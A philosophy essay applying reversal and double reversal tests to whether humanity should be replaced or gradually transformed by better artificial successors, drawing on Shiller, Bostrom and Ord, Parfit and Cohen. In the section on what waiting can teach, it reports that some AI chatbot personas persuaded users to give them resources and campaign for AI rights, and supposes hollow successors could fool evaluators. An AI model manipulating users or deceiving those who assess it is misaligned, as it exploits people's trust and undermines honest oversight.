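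One could invent a scale, such as the share of the world's people who are human, counting any successors as people. That share is now 100 per cent, so it can fall but not rise. An optimum at the end of a scale is also less of a coincidence than one in the middle, because if more of something is always better, the highest value is best.

The opposite change could also be replacing humanity with worse beings. Someone who prefers humanity would reject this too, so she has to explain why both changes are bad. She can easily answer that both would end humanity. This resembles the argument from transition costs, which also counts against change in both directions. But Shiller denies that the end of humanity is a serious loss if better beings follow, so this answer only restates their disagreement.

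It is more useful to ask about a single trait, about an earlier species, or about a world in which the successors came first.

### Varying one trait

Bostrom and Ord apply their test to new people as well as existing ones. They point out that parents already influence what their children will be like, for instance by taking folic acid or putting off pregnancy. One can ask similar questions about the Earth's future population, whoever belongs to it. If its average well-being will be 100 units, would 110 be better? Would 90 be better?

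Almost everyone who prefers humanity would say that 110 is better and 90 is worse, so they pass the reversal test. They object to an increase only when it comes with different inhabitants. Someone who thinks the present human lifespan is ideal has more to explain because, as Shiller remarks, it is unlikely that the best lifespan for intelligent creatures happens to be the human one.

This way of applying the test therefore undermines the defence that human traits are already at the right level, but not a preference for human beings as such. Suppose someone values a future at its well-being plus a bonus of 60 if its inhabitants are human. She prefers humans with a well-being of 100, which she values at 160, to successors with a well-being of 150, and she still welcomes any improvement in human lives. Varying well-being up and down won't reveal the bonus. The coincidence argument won't reveal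 it either, because with only two populations to compare, it isn't very surprising if the present one is better.

Someone who would refuse any successor, however good, seems committed to the surprising view that humans are better than every population that designers could ever create. Being human herself helps explain her preference but does not justify it. It is more informative to ask how much better the successors would have to be for her to accept them. If she would choose miserable humans over successors with wonderful lives, she can hardly say that she is only correcting for some overlooked merit of human life.

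### Looking back at Australopithecus

In Bostrom and Ord's example, a tribe of *Australopithecus* debates whether to enhance its own intelligence, and nobody replaces it. Only as an illustration of replacement, suppose *Australopithecus* could have died out gradually and comfortably, leaving the land to humans who were not its descendants. Should it have refused?

Anyone who thinks humans should have replaced an earlier kind of being can't also hold that a better kind should never replace an existing one, so she needs to say why humans are different. In a hypothetical sequence of ten kinds of being, each kind replaces the one before. Members of each kind approve of all the replacements that led to them and oppose the next one. If each group claims that its own kind is the best of the ten, at least nine groups are wrong. A human who approves of the past replacement and opposes the next one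 needs a reason to think she isn't making the same mistake.

People can be glad of an outcome without approving of what led to it. A woman whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad she exists and still wish the war had never happened. Similarly, a human might be glad to be alive and still think *Australopithecus* would have been right to refuse to be replaced by humans, especially since it could not have known how humans would turn out.

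Asking about living animals avoids the problem of hindsight. Suppose humans live better lives than chimpanzees and could make better use of their forests. Should chimpanzees gradually die out to make room for more humans? Many people who are glad that humans came after *Australopithecus* would say no. Shiller goes much further, saying in a footnote that it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and devote the resources to artificial creatures. A reader who rejects this wants to keep kinds of being other than her own, so loyalty to humans can't be her only motive. She might be biased towards what exists, or she might think that wild animals have a value that does not depend on how well their lives go.

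### Swapping the default

Swapping the two populations tests whether a judgment depends on which came first. In this version, also an illustration, the successors have always lived on Earth and humans have never existed. The successors could dwindle comfortably and leave the planet to newly created humans, whose lives would be good but somewhat worse than the successors'. As before, nobody kills or coerces anyone. A person's answers to the two versions can combine in four ways.

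| If humans came first | If successors came first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the humans | Bring in the humans | She favours humans or thinks human lives have some extra value |
| Keep the humans | Keep the successors | She favours whoever is already there |
| Bring in the successors | Keep the successors | She goes by well-being |
| Bring in the successors | Bring in the humans | She favours whatever is new |

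Status quo bias would produce the second pattern. Someone with the first pattern may still have some status quo bias, because a large enough preference for humans would hide it. Asking how well off the successors would need to be can separate the two. Suppose that human well-being is 100, and that she adds *h* to the value of a future for being human and *s* for belonging to whoever is already there. Then:

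- when humans are there first, she is indifferent if the successors' well-being is 100 + *h* + *s*
- when the successors are there first, she is indifferent if it is 100 + *h* − *s*

If these two points are 180 and 140, *h* is 60 and *s* is 20, so her preference for humans is three times as strong as her preference for whoever is already there. Real preferences may not add up this simply, but anyone can ask herself the two questions and see whether her answers differ.

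If someone's answer changes when humans and their successors swap places, that does not prove she has made an error. In the portfolio experiments, researchers changed only a label, but this swap also changes which civilisation would end after thousands of years. Conservatives about value, who think that ending a long tradition is a loss in itself, would want to keep whichever civilisation had one. They would therefore give the same answers as people with status quo bias.

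A person asked to imagine a world without humans may also feel that something has been lost, and may see creating humans as bringing them back. This would make the status quo effect look smaller than it is.

### When the alternative is nothing

In the replacement case, humanity could have carried on. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider what people should do if humanity could not survive, for instance because of irreversible climate change or incurable viruses. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. If that fails, they think it would be worth creating artificial successors to preserve some of what humanity leaves behind.

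Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her seriously ill daughter in case the girl dies. They imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, taking on their memories, manners and affections. These robots would probably not be conscious, at least not as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that the robots would still preserve part of the world's value, because they could behave morally, add to knowledge and perhaps restart biological life from chemicals.

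The possibility of restarting life is the most convincing of these reasons. If the robots feel nothing, it is hard to see who would benefit from their kindness to one another. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that philosophers such as Guy Kahane and Peter Singer would probably grant the robots only instrumental value, as a means to something else.

Even if the robots have some value, accepting them as a last resort doesn't commit anyone to accepting replacement. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100, the robots' future is worth 30 and an empty world is worth nothing. Someone who prefers 30 to nothing can consistently prefer 100 to 30. If humanity has a chance *q* of surviving and no robots in reserve, refusing replacement has an expected value of 100*q*, so replacement would be better only if *q* were below 30 per cent. Keeping the robots in reserve raises the expected value to 100*q* + 30(1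 − *q*), which is better than replacement whenever *q* is above zero. Lavazza and Vilaça consider such a reserve for sudden catastrophes.

These successors are a poorer substitute for humanity, whereas Shiller's are an improvement on it. Lavazza and Vilaça mention improved successors only briefly. They say that if people could make conscious successors, one could imagine a project to create a more just and less violent society. They consider this totally unattainable today and ask who could decide on it without universal agreement.

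### Risk, irreversibility and waiting

Lavazza and Vilaça also warn that once humanity is extinct, nobody can correct a bad choice of successors. In the debate about enhancement, Bostrom and Ord replied to the argument from risk by comparing expected gains and losses. If people can learn more before they commit, the comparison should also include the option of waiting.

Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100. The successors' future has a probability of 0.8 of being worth 150 and is otherwise worth nothing, perhaps because they turn out to feel nothing. The three policies then have these expected values:

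| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humanity permanently | 100 | 100 |
| Replace humanity now | 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 | 120 |
| Find out first, and replace humanity only if the successors are good | 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 | 140 |

Replacing humanity now is better than keeping it permanently, but first finding out whether the successors are hollow is better still, ignoring any losses from delay. Economists call the additional 20 units quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If people could bring humanity back without any loss, they could also get 140 by replacing it now and reversing the decision if the successors proved hollow.

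This reason for caution does not depend on bias. If the successors were here first and replacing them with humans were the irreversible gamble, the same reasoning would support keeping the successors for now.

However, it does not support refusing forever, because even someone who dislikes risk should prefer to find out first. Suppose she measures each outcome by the square root of its value, so that 100 counts as 10 and 150 as about 12.2. Replacing humanity now is then worth 9.8 to her, slightly less than the 10 from keeping it. Finding out first is worth 11.8, more than either.

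If the successors are good, waiting delays their better lives. If value builds up evenly over time and waiting takes up a fraction *f* of the whole future, finding out first is worth 140 − 40*f*. That is better than replacing humanity now unless the wait takes up more than half of the future. Waiting a thousand years out of a million would lose 0.04 units. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes and disputes a similar comparison by Bostrom, that faster technology might save billions of lives, whereas extinction could prevent more than 10²³. On those figures, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than speed.

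The danger that humanity dies out without successors during the wait could matter more. If this has probability *d*, waiting is worth (1 − *d*) × 140, which is less than 120 once *d* exceeds about 14 per cent. A reserve of successors would also reduce this danger.

### What waiting can teach

The figure of 140 assumes that people will learn the truth. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's original analysis concerned information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone goes ahead with the irreversible project. Some knowledge about successors might arrive this way, for example through better theories of consciousness. But people may be able to learn how a society of artificial beings works only by creating one. They could start with a small community, though if its members were conscious, reversing the experiment by shutting it down would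 not be harmless.

Successors might also pass a test that they should fail. If a hollow successor has a chance *e* of convincing people that it is good, finding out first is worth 140 − 20*e*. If every hollow successor would convince them, the value falls back to 120 and waiting achieves nothing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* notes that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily making any progress in moral philosophy. More capable systems would presumably be more persuasive, whether or not they deserved to be believed.

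People who think nobody could ever know whether a machine is conscious therefore can't argue for waiting to find out. With these numbers, they have to choose between replacing humanity now, which is worth 120, and keeping it, which is worth 100. They could still refuse to replace it because they dislike risk, or because they think the chance that the successors are good is below two-thirds, the point at which the two options are equal in value.

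The people who eventually learn the truth must also be willing to act on it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that keeping humanity going so that later generations can decide whether it should continue is unlikely to help in the worst futures, because people there are unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect and agree to stop. In the replacement case, later generations might live in comfort and never want to give way, which would make waiting the same as permanent refusal. If the chance that they would hand over to good successors is *u*, waiting is worth 100 + 40*u*, which is better than replacing humanity now only if *u* is more than one half.

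A biased person could therefore keep calling for more evidence and never find it sufficient. To guard against this, she could say in advance what would convince her. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is a little more specific about when handing over to AIs might be acceptable. It allows that a future humanity might choose this after reflection, but recommends that people first become wiser, individually and collectively. *Eigenism* (2026) also rejects rapid replacement without calling for society to stay as it is. It proposes that AIs should not have significant autonomy until society has assimilated them.

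### Whether people believe the successors are better

The replacement case assumes this uncertainty away, but people may not believe the assumption. With the numbers above, someone who suspects there is more than a one in three chance that the successors' future will be worthless would keep humanity, even if she gave no weight to its being human or being there first. Her answer would look like bias only because the person asking assumed she had no such doubts.

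There are good reasons for such doubts. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing, and that an AI society might be more like one hive mind than a nation of individuals. If art comes mostly from the human drive to impress others, and music is a by-product of how human brains work, AIs designed for some other goal might have neither. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) finds the claim that posthumanity would be better than present humanity seriously deficient. That claim is about what humans might become, but people could doubt the equivalent claim about machines for similar reasons.

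Doubts of this kind concern what successors would be like, so they are no reason to prefer humanity to successors who really are better. Shiller makes this point about anyone who rejects his conclusion because they think artificial minds are impossible or unknowable. He considers that position very reasonable, especially the claim that nobody could know, but says that it doesn't settle the moral question. If people later came to understand consciousness well enough to recognise it in machines, such a critic would have no objection left. Accepting replacement in the imagined case also doesn't commit anyone to accepting it for the AI systems that companies are likely to build.

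Alexander says he would still feel some resistance to AI replacing humanity even if everything went as well as possible. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, yet he thinks nearly everyone would want humanity to defeat them if it could. But this example involves killing, which the replacement case leaves out. Alexander himself explains that rights to life, liberty and property take priority, and that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. So his example doesn't show that he would prefer humanity to peaceful successors.

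A person can check whether she is resisting the assumption by changing the part she finds hard to believe. If she doubts that machines can be conscious, she can imagine biological successors with brains like ours. If she then accepts replacement, she was probably worried about consciousness. If she still refuses, she must have some other reason, such as a suspicion that the description leaves something out. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some of what people value may be real but too subtle to put into words. If so, successors who were happier, kinder and more creative might still lack something nobody thought to mention.

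### Better by whose standards

A judge could score every possible population by how closely it resembled humanity. Humanity would get full marks, and a change in any direction would lower the score. The scoring method guarantees that humanity is a local optimum, so there is no coincidence to explain. Successors could equally score every population by its resemblance to themselves and put themselves first.

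Most human standards are not like this. People value kindness, health and knowledge, and often think they fall short. Shiller remarks that we don't consider ourselves lucky to be rash, cruel or susceptible to cancer. The replacement case describes the successors as happier and kinder than humans, so they do better by ordinary human standards. Humans are certain to do better only if the standard favours a feature that the successors can't have. One example is naturalness, meaning being the product of undirected natural forces. Shiller says that artificial beings lack this by definition, but that making it a chief virtue would be ad hoc.

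Human judges may still find it hard to apply their standards fairly. In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs make beautiful art that humans can no more understand than a caveman could understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*. A human critic can't tell such art from elaborate nonsense. She could take its quality on trust, but then she wouldn't really be judging it, and if she marks down everything she doesn't understand, she will favour successors who resemble her.

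People also disagree about which human standard to use. *Eigenism* presents an AI version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a huge population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose the same resources could support one billion humans with well-being of 100 each or 20 billion digital minds with well-being of 10 each. The digital population has twice the total well-being and a tenth of the average. Someone who prefers the humans here may care more about how well each life goes than about the total. In the original replacement case, each successor is happier than any human has ever been, so this problem doesn't arise, but Shiller's argument about using resources efficiently can reintroduce it.

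CLR's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* (2017), from a group that works on reducing suffering, discusses a hypothetical AI that understands human values better than humans do and reaches an anti-natalist verdict on biological existence (BAAN stands for "benevolent artificial anti-natalism"). Such an AI might not settle the matter, because it can't correct people's biases if they trust it only when it agrees with them, and if they trust it whatever it concludes, the outcome depends on whether its builders got it right. Alexander thinks that making a successor worth being proud of takes the same work as making one that people could trust with this decision.

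*Alignment and succession* rejects the demand for a neutral verdict. It argues that people may protect their lineage and keep their goals even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be "more optimal". A commenter replies that this is self-defeating, because the founders and employees of AI companies could use the same reasoning to ignore the post's arguments and protect their businesses. The reply doesn't show that people must give way to anyone who claims to have a better plan for the world. But someone who relies on this permission to keep her goals is no longer claiming that the human future is better, so the reversal test has no value judgment to examine.

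## The double reversal test and gradual change into posthuman or machine forms

People who fail the simple reversal test can still object that a change would be too disruptive or too risky, or that it would not benefit anyone who already exists. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to answer these objections. It is easier to apply to gradual transformation than to replacement, because its main example concerns a quantity that rises and falls in people already alive.

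### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a hazardous chemical has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The chemical will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone less intelligent. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take it.

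Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy is permanent, everyone will end up more intelligent than before the disaster. People could prevent this by adding more of the chemical to the water or by having simple brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think that either would be absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

Suppose that average intelligence starts at 100 on some scale, the poison takes away 10 and the therapy adds 10.

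| Stage | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison arrives, no therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poison present, everyone has the therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| Poison clears | 0 | +10 | 110 |

A society that was never poisoned could go from 100 to 110 by using the therapy alone. Bostrom and Ord argue that the consequences would be equivalent, so anyone who would leave the poisoned society at 110 should think it good for the unpoisoned one to get there too.

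The general test is for someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad overall consequences. She considers whether she would offset a natural change in the parameter, and whether she would undo the offset once the natural change went away. If she would offset the change but not undo the offset, there is a strong prima facie case (one that stands unless rebutted) for making the same intervention even when there is nothing to offset.

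Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to ageing. If an environmental threat were about to shorten healthy life, slowing ageing might be a good way to compensate. If the threat then passed, hardly anyone would recommend heavy smoking to bring lifespans back down. They use the same reasoning for a therapy that raises intelligence but that only the rich can afford. If a toxin threatened only the rich, most people would let them use the therapy, and would not want them to inject themselves with a neurotoxin once the threat had gone. Bostrom and Ord infer that developing the therapy would be good overall, despite its effect on equality.

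### Two meanings of "status quo"

"Status quo" can mean the present value of a quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) calls these the average value conception and the default position conception. In ordinary debates about enhancement they coincide, since intelligence stays roughly where it is unless somebody acts. In the poisoned society they differ twice, because people have to act to stay at 100 when the poison arrives and again when it clears.

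Someone attached to the present value would therefore act both times, and someone attached to the default would not act either time. Most people would act the first time and not the second, so neither attachment explains both answers. The simplest explanation is that they think more intelligence is better than less, and so prefer 100 to 90 and 110 to 100.

Philosophical Disquisitions treats the switch from one conception to the other as a sign that people's attachment to present values is unprincipled. Bostrom and Ord draw the stronger conclusion that the enhancement would be good. This is also more useful, because a person can give both answers without being attached to the status quo in either sense. Her mistake, if she has made one, is opposing the same enhancement when nobody has poisoned the water.

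Bostrom and Ord believe the second answer already accounts for the replies to the simple test. As the poison clears, schools must adapt to cleverer children, just as they would after direct enhancement. People run the same risk of inventing worse weapons. If evolution had made 100 the best level, people should want to return to it. The people who benefit already exist, so a person-affecting view counts their gain. Someone who, all things considered, would let intelligence rise has implicitly judged that these worries don't outweigh the benefits.

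This works only if she has considered all of them. Someone who recoils at the thought of poisoning a reservoir may never go on to consider weapons or schools.

### When the costs differ

Christian Weidemann objected in a 2009 chapter on the ethics of nanotechnology that the double reversal test can confuse matters. He thinks the practical question for much human enhancement may be precisely how transition costs compare with benefits.

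The two societies can face different costs. Let *B* be the lasting benefit of going from 100 to 110 and *T* the cost of adjusting to it. Let *C* be the cost of giving everyone the therapy, and *R* the cost of the poison or surgery that would cancel the gain. Then:

- the poisoned society should leave the gain alone if *B* − *T* > −*R*
- the society that was never poisoned should enhance its members if *B* − *T* − *C* > 0

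If *B* is 5, *T* is 3, *C* is 4 and *R* is 1, leaving the gain alone is worth 2 (*B* − *T*) and cancelling it is worth −1 (−*R*), but enhancing people who were never poisoned is worth −2 (*B* − *T* − *C*). It would then be right to accept the gain in the poisoned society and refuse to produce it in the other, because the poisoned society had already borne the burden of the therapy (*C*) to prevent brain damage.

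Bostrom and Ord stipulate that the therapy is safe and affordable, which makes *C* small. If *C* and *R* are both zero, the two conditions are the same. Weidemann's objection therefore matters more for real technologies, which need trials and factories, and may provoke years of political conflict. A person can learn from the double test that she thinks a higher level of intelligence is worth having, but she still has to find out whether it is worth the expense and disruption of the transition.

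Bostrom and Ord discuss one such difference. People in the poisoned society might already be used to the therapy, so they might feel less uneasy about keeping it. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this would matter much in realistic cases, and find it utterly implausible that it could be reason enough to oppose enhancement.

### A version without the poisoning

Bostrom and Ord concede that the two societies may differ in ways unrelated to consequences. For example, the poisoned society only allows its intelligence to rise, whereas the other society acts to raise it. Bostrom and Ord consider such differences compatible with their conclusion, which is only about consequences.

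The concession also raises a doubt about the evidence. In the thought experiment, people can stay at 100 only by damaging healthy brains or preventing injured ones from recovering. Someone might refuse because she thinks poisoning people is wrong, whatever she thinks of a world at 110. Omission bias could produce the same refusal.

The problem disappears if the therapy is a pill that people must take every year. When the poison clears, people who stop taking the pill stay at 100, and those who continue rise to 110. The rise then requires action and can be prevented without injuring anyone. Someone who would keep taking the pill does seem to value the higher level. In the height example, by contrast, people might well stop taking the growth hormone because they see no benefit in being taller.

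### Forty disasters

A critic might say that enhancing healthy people sets a precedent, since people who have done it once may keep doing it, whereas people who were only treating an injury may not. Bostrom and Ord reply in a footnote that the critic must show both that direct enhancement is significantly more likely to lead to further enhancement than treatment followed by recovery, and that further enhancement would be bad.

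Bostrom and Ord then imagine a series of disasters. Each releases a neurotoxin. People compensate with a therapy, and their intelligence rises when the toxin disappears. By the end, people are much more intelligent than today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should at any point have left the damage untreated, or kept the toxin in place to prevent the rise.

The people in their series could remain entirely biological, but a similar series ends with people who are mostly machine. Suppose each toxin temporarily disables 10 of the brain's original 100 units of function, and surgeons compensate with a permanent implant that supplies 10 units. When the toxin clears, the living tissue recovers and the implant keeps working.

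| Disasters so far | Living function | Artificial function | Artificial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 100 | 400 | 80% |

People become mostly artificial because the machinery outgrows the brain they were born with, not because surgeons replace living tissue with machinery.

Reversal could still be right at some step, for ordinary reasons. Suppose the first rise in function brings 10 units of benefit, each later rise brings one unit less, and adjusting to each rise always takes away 4 units. The sixth rise is still worth having, the seventh makes no difference, and from the eighth onwards people would do better to switch off each new implant once its toxin had cleared. They would still have a reason to fit the implant while the toxin lasted.

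This stopping point depends on how much extra function is worth, and would be the same if the extra function came from living cells. Someone who thinks people should stop because the parts are artificial needs a different reason. Perhaps the implants depend on a manufacturer that could switch them off, so each one gives a company more power over its customers. Or perhaps the implants have no conscious experience, and a growing share of what people say and do happens without any. Either worry could justify reversal at an early step, before the benefits of extra function run out.

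### From each step to the whole

The series of disasters avoids the simple test's weakness on very large changes by dividing a large change into many small ones. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then, if each stage is better overall than the one before, the last stage must be better than the first. Someone who accepts transitivity but thinks the whole change is bad must therefore reject at least one step. If she gives extra weight to what already exists, for instance, she may reject a step that brings only a slight gain.

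Someone who objects to the end result of gradual change may be unable to say which step was wrong. Suppose each step brings 2 units of benefit that everyone notices and takes away 3 units of something nobody would miss in such a small amount, such as the ability to understand how earlier generations felt. Each step looks like a gain of 2 but is a net loss of 1. After 40 steps, people are 40 units worse off, although they approved of every step.

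To use this defence, she has to name something that a series of small changes could gradually remove. She can then compare the first stage directly with the last to see whether it is gone. This direct comparison sets familiar people against very strange ones, so status quo bias can have more influence, but comparing one step at a time makes small losses easy to overlook. If the two methods disagree, neither deserves automatic trust.

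The people judging each step also change. Those who approve the fortieth implant already have 39, and may no longer care about things that mattered to those who approved the first. Their approval shows that the step is acceptable by their current standards, but perhaps nobody has ever approved of the whole series by the standards people had at the start.

Humanity might end over a series of implants even if no single implant ends it. One implant doesn't stop a person from being human, and one more never seems to make the difference, but it doesn't follow that people would still be human after 40. By the same reasoning, a man who loses his hair one strand at a time would never go bald. Deciding how to use the word "human" would not settle whether it would be bad for humanity to end this way.

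### Whether anyone survives the series

If the people who start the series don't survive it, the benefits at the end go to somebody else. Derek Parfit explored this kind of problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* through a range of imagined operations he called the Combined Spectrum. At one end, surgeons leave him as he is. At the other, they destroy his body and make a person just like Greta Garbo out of new matter. In between, they replace a larger and larger share of his cells, so the resulting person is less and less like him in body and mind.

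Parfit survives at the near end and not at the far end, yet it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could ever determine whether he lives or dies. He concluded that in the middle cases there may be no answer to whether the resulting person is him. He also concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, rather than identity. These connections can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

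Each case in Parfit's spectrum is a separate operation that takes him straight to the result. The implant series takes many years, and people keep forming memories and plans between operations. Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such connections. If each step preserved 95 per cent of the existing connections, an unbroken chain would link the person at the start to the person at the end, but only about 13 per cent of the original connections would remain after 40 steps. Because Parfit thought the direct connections mattered as well as the chain, on his view someone at the start could reasonably feel that the final person was only partly her own future, even though there was no moment at which she died.

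Psychological connections also weaken over an ordinary life. A woman of 80, for example, may remember little of being 8. Bostrom and Ord rely on a similar fact when they compare radical enhancement to growing up, and their comparison shows that profound psychological change can benefit the person who undergoes it.

Bostrom and Ord answer the worry that a radically enhanced adult would be "a different person" by discussing people who develop into "rather different kinds of persons". But becoming a different kind of person is not the same as becoming a different individual. Most people think an adult is a very different kind of person from the child she was, but still the same individual. If radical enhancement would end one individual and begin another, it would not be comparable to growing up.

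An adult also has more to lose than a child of six, who has few long-term commitments. She may have a marriage or a vocation that would mean nothing to her after enough implants. If the change is slow, she can adapt her commitments as she goes, much as people already do over a long life, but this only reduces the problem.

### Artificial persons and missing births

In the next series, people respond to a threat by adding new individuals instead of changing existing ones. Suppose pollution reduces births and the human population falls from 8 billion to 7 billion. People make up the shortfall by creating a billion artificial persons, who are conscious and live as well as humans do. Later the pollution clears and the human population returns to 8 billion, which makes 9 billion persons in all. Should people then get rid of the artificial persons to restore the original total?

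Nearly everyone would say no to killing the artificial persons. That answer doesn't show that creating a billion of them would have been good even if births had never fallen, although the reasoning of the double reversal test implies that it does. Killing them would wrong them because each has a life to lose, but leaving them uncreated would have wronged nobody, because they had no lives to lose yet.

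Parents can be in the same position. Suppose doctors wrongly tell a couple that their only child will die, and the couple have a second because they can't bear to be childless. The first child recovers. It would be monstrous to get rid of the second, but that doesn't show that the couple should have had two children if the first had never been ill.

Keeping the water poisoned would deny people higher intelligence, the same benefit that direct enhancement would have given them. Anyone who objects to the poison for this reason therefore also has a reason to value the enhancement. Loss aversion does not easily explain the objection, because people in the poisoned society have never lived at 110 and so would be missing a gain. The case of the artificial persons is different because they already have their lives, and killing them would cause a kind of harm that never creating them could not.

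The double test supports transforming existing people more strongly than replacing them, mainly because the people who change in the implant series also benefit, at least for as long as they survive the change. On a person-affecting view, their gain is a reason for the change. Giving a good life to someone who would not otherwise exist is not a reason to create her on this view, even though she has strong claims once she exists.

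People could also restore the old total without killing anyone. Suppose artificial persons live about as long as humans do, and new ones exist only if somebody builds them. Once births recover, people could stop building them, and the total would gradually fall back to 8 billion. Someone who wants to keep building them just to hold the total at 9 billion does think that additional artificial persons make the world better. A total utilitarian would say this if the additional lives did not make others worse off. Someone with a person-affecting view could consistently let the number fall. Both held these views about adding happy people before the pollution, and it gives neither a reason to change her mind.

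### When there is no room for both

Repeating this series does not replace humanity, because the human population returns to 8 billion each time births recover. After 32 rounds there would be 32 billion artificial persons, or 80 per cent of the total, but still 8 billion humans. The second half of the double test arises only if the natural threat goes away, which here means that human births have recovered and humanity still exists.

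If the Earth could support only 8 billion persons, the series would turn out differently. When the pollution cleared, people could have human children again, but a billion artificial persons would already have filled the available places. Nobody should kill the artificial persons to make room, so the number of humans would stay at 7 billion. After seven such rounds, 1 billion humans would share the Earth with 7 billion artificial persons, and one more drop in births could end humanity.

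Each refusal to kill would be right, yet humanity could still approach its end without anyone having judged that artificial persons make better inhabitants. People would only have put the claims of existing individuals ahead of those of children not yet conceived. They would have to compare the two populations when artificial persons died of old age and somebody had to decide who would replace them. The double reversal test would not help then, because nobody would be correcting a shortfall or undoing a correction. People would face the choice Shiller describes, between using the available resources for humans or for artificial beings.

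Some technologies are hard to assign to either series. Suppose a disease destroys people's brains, and doctors can save the information in them only by scanning each patient and running a copy of her mind on a computer. The scan is a treatment, like an implant, if the copy is the patient, but if the copy is somebody new, the patient has died and a successor has her memories. On Parfit's view, this difference may matter less than it seems, because the copy would have most of the psychological connections he cared about. Someone who thinks a person can't outlive her brain would call the procedure replacement, even if doctors scanned people one at a time over several centuries.

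## Existing value as a reason to keep humanity

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something of greater value. On this view, when human children and artificial persons compete for the same land and energy, it isn't enough to ask which of them would use the resources better. If Cohen is right, someone who wants to keep humanity partly because it already exists may not be making a mistake.

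### Cherishing a particular thing

Utilitarians treat valuable things as containers of value. If a painting matters only for its beauty, someone should destroy it if they could get a more beautiful one by doing so and nothing else would be lost. Cohen thinks this treats the painting as dispensable. He claims that a thing with value of its own deserves to be cherished, and that someone who happily exchanges a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso does not cherish the Tintoretto. She can sensibly say that she will value it until something better comes along, but she can't decide to cherish it on those terms. If she cares only about the amount of value in the world, she can regret that nobody replaced a destroyed painting, but not the loss of that particular painting. Cohen concludes that people who value things properly will be somewhat biased towards keeping the ones that exist.

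The most doubtful part of Cohen's argument is the claim that everything valuable deserves cherishing. Perhaps only things that somebody already loves deserve it, and a stranger choosing between the two paintings should choose the more beautiful one. Cohen needs the claim to cover everything valuable, because he thinks the reason to keep a valuable thing applies even to people with no connection to it.

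Cohen calls the value of a thing as the particular thing it is *particular value*, and distinguishes it from *personal value*, which a thing has through its relation to somebody. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress and wouldn't accept a finer one as a substitute, because it isn't the one she wore. Cohen applies both ideas to humanity. He thinks people have a reason to preserve human beings because human beings exhibit a certain form of value, and an additional reason because "they are us". The additional reason is a kind of partiality that an artificial judge would not share, but particular value, if it exists, should matter to such a judge as much as to a human.

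Pugh and colleagues also offer two cases that help to show how much particular value matters by itself. Suppose Michelangelo had carved *David* from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that he should have left *David* alone, and many people would agree. Now suppose there was enough material for both, and that as soon as Michelangelo finished *Eve* he had an idea for something better still, which he could make only by destroying her. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable, yet she exists and is valuable, just as *David* is. Pugh and colleagues think *David* has a stronger claim because of its long history with the people who have admired it. If so, the mere existence of a valuable thing gives us less reason to preserve it than Cohen supposes.

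A consequentialist could go further and do without particular value. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass points out that treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake can explain many of Cohen's cases. *David* then contains more value than its beauty alone gives it, and destroying it for a slightly more beautiful statue would lose more value than it gained. Humanity has a great deal of history, so this would strengthen the case against replacing it, but not with successors who are better even when that history is counted. Sass allows that people may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote the value they contain, which would bring back something close to Cohen's view.

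### What is wrong with preferring the status quo?

Nebel's definition of status quo bias leaves open whether the bias is irrational. Nebel begins with theories that do not rely on Cohen's principle, such as subjective theories of reasons, which hold that all of a person's reasons for preferring one thing to another ultimately come from what that person wants. Economists often assume such a theory and also call status quo bias irrational, but Nebel argues that they are not entitled to do both.

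Subjectivists can criticise a preference that rests on ignorance, such as when someone stays in a badly paid job only because she doesn't know what other jobs are like. But people also favour the status quo when they know just as much about the alternatives. A subjectivist could insist that a rational person would ignore which option is current, but that assumes what she has to show.

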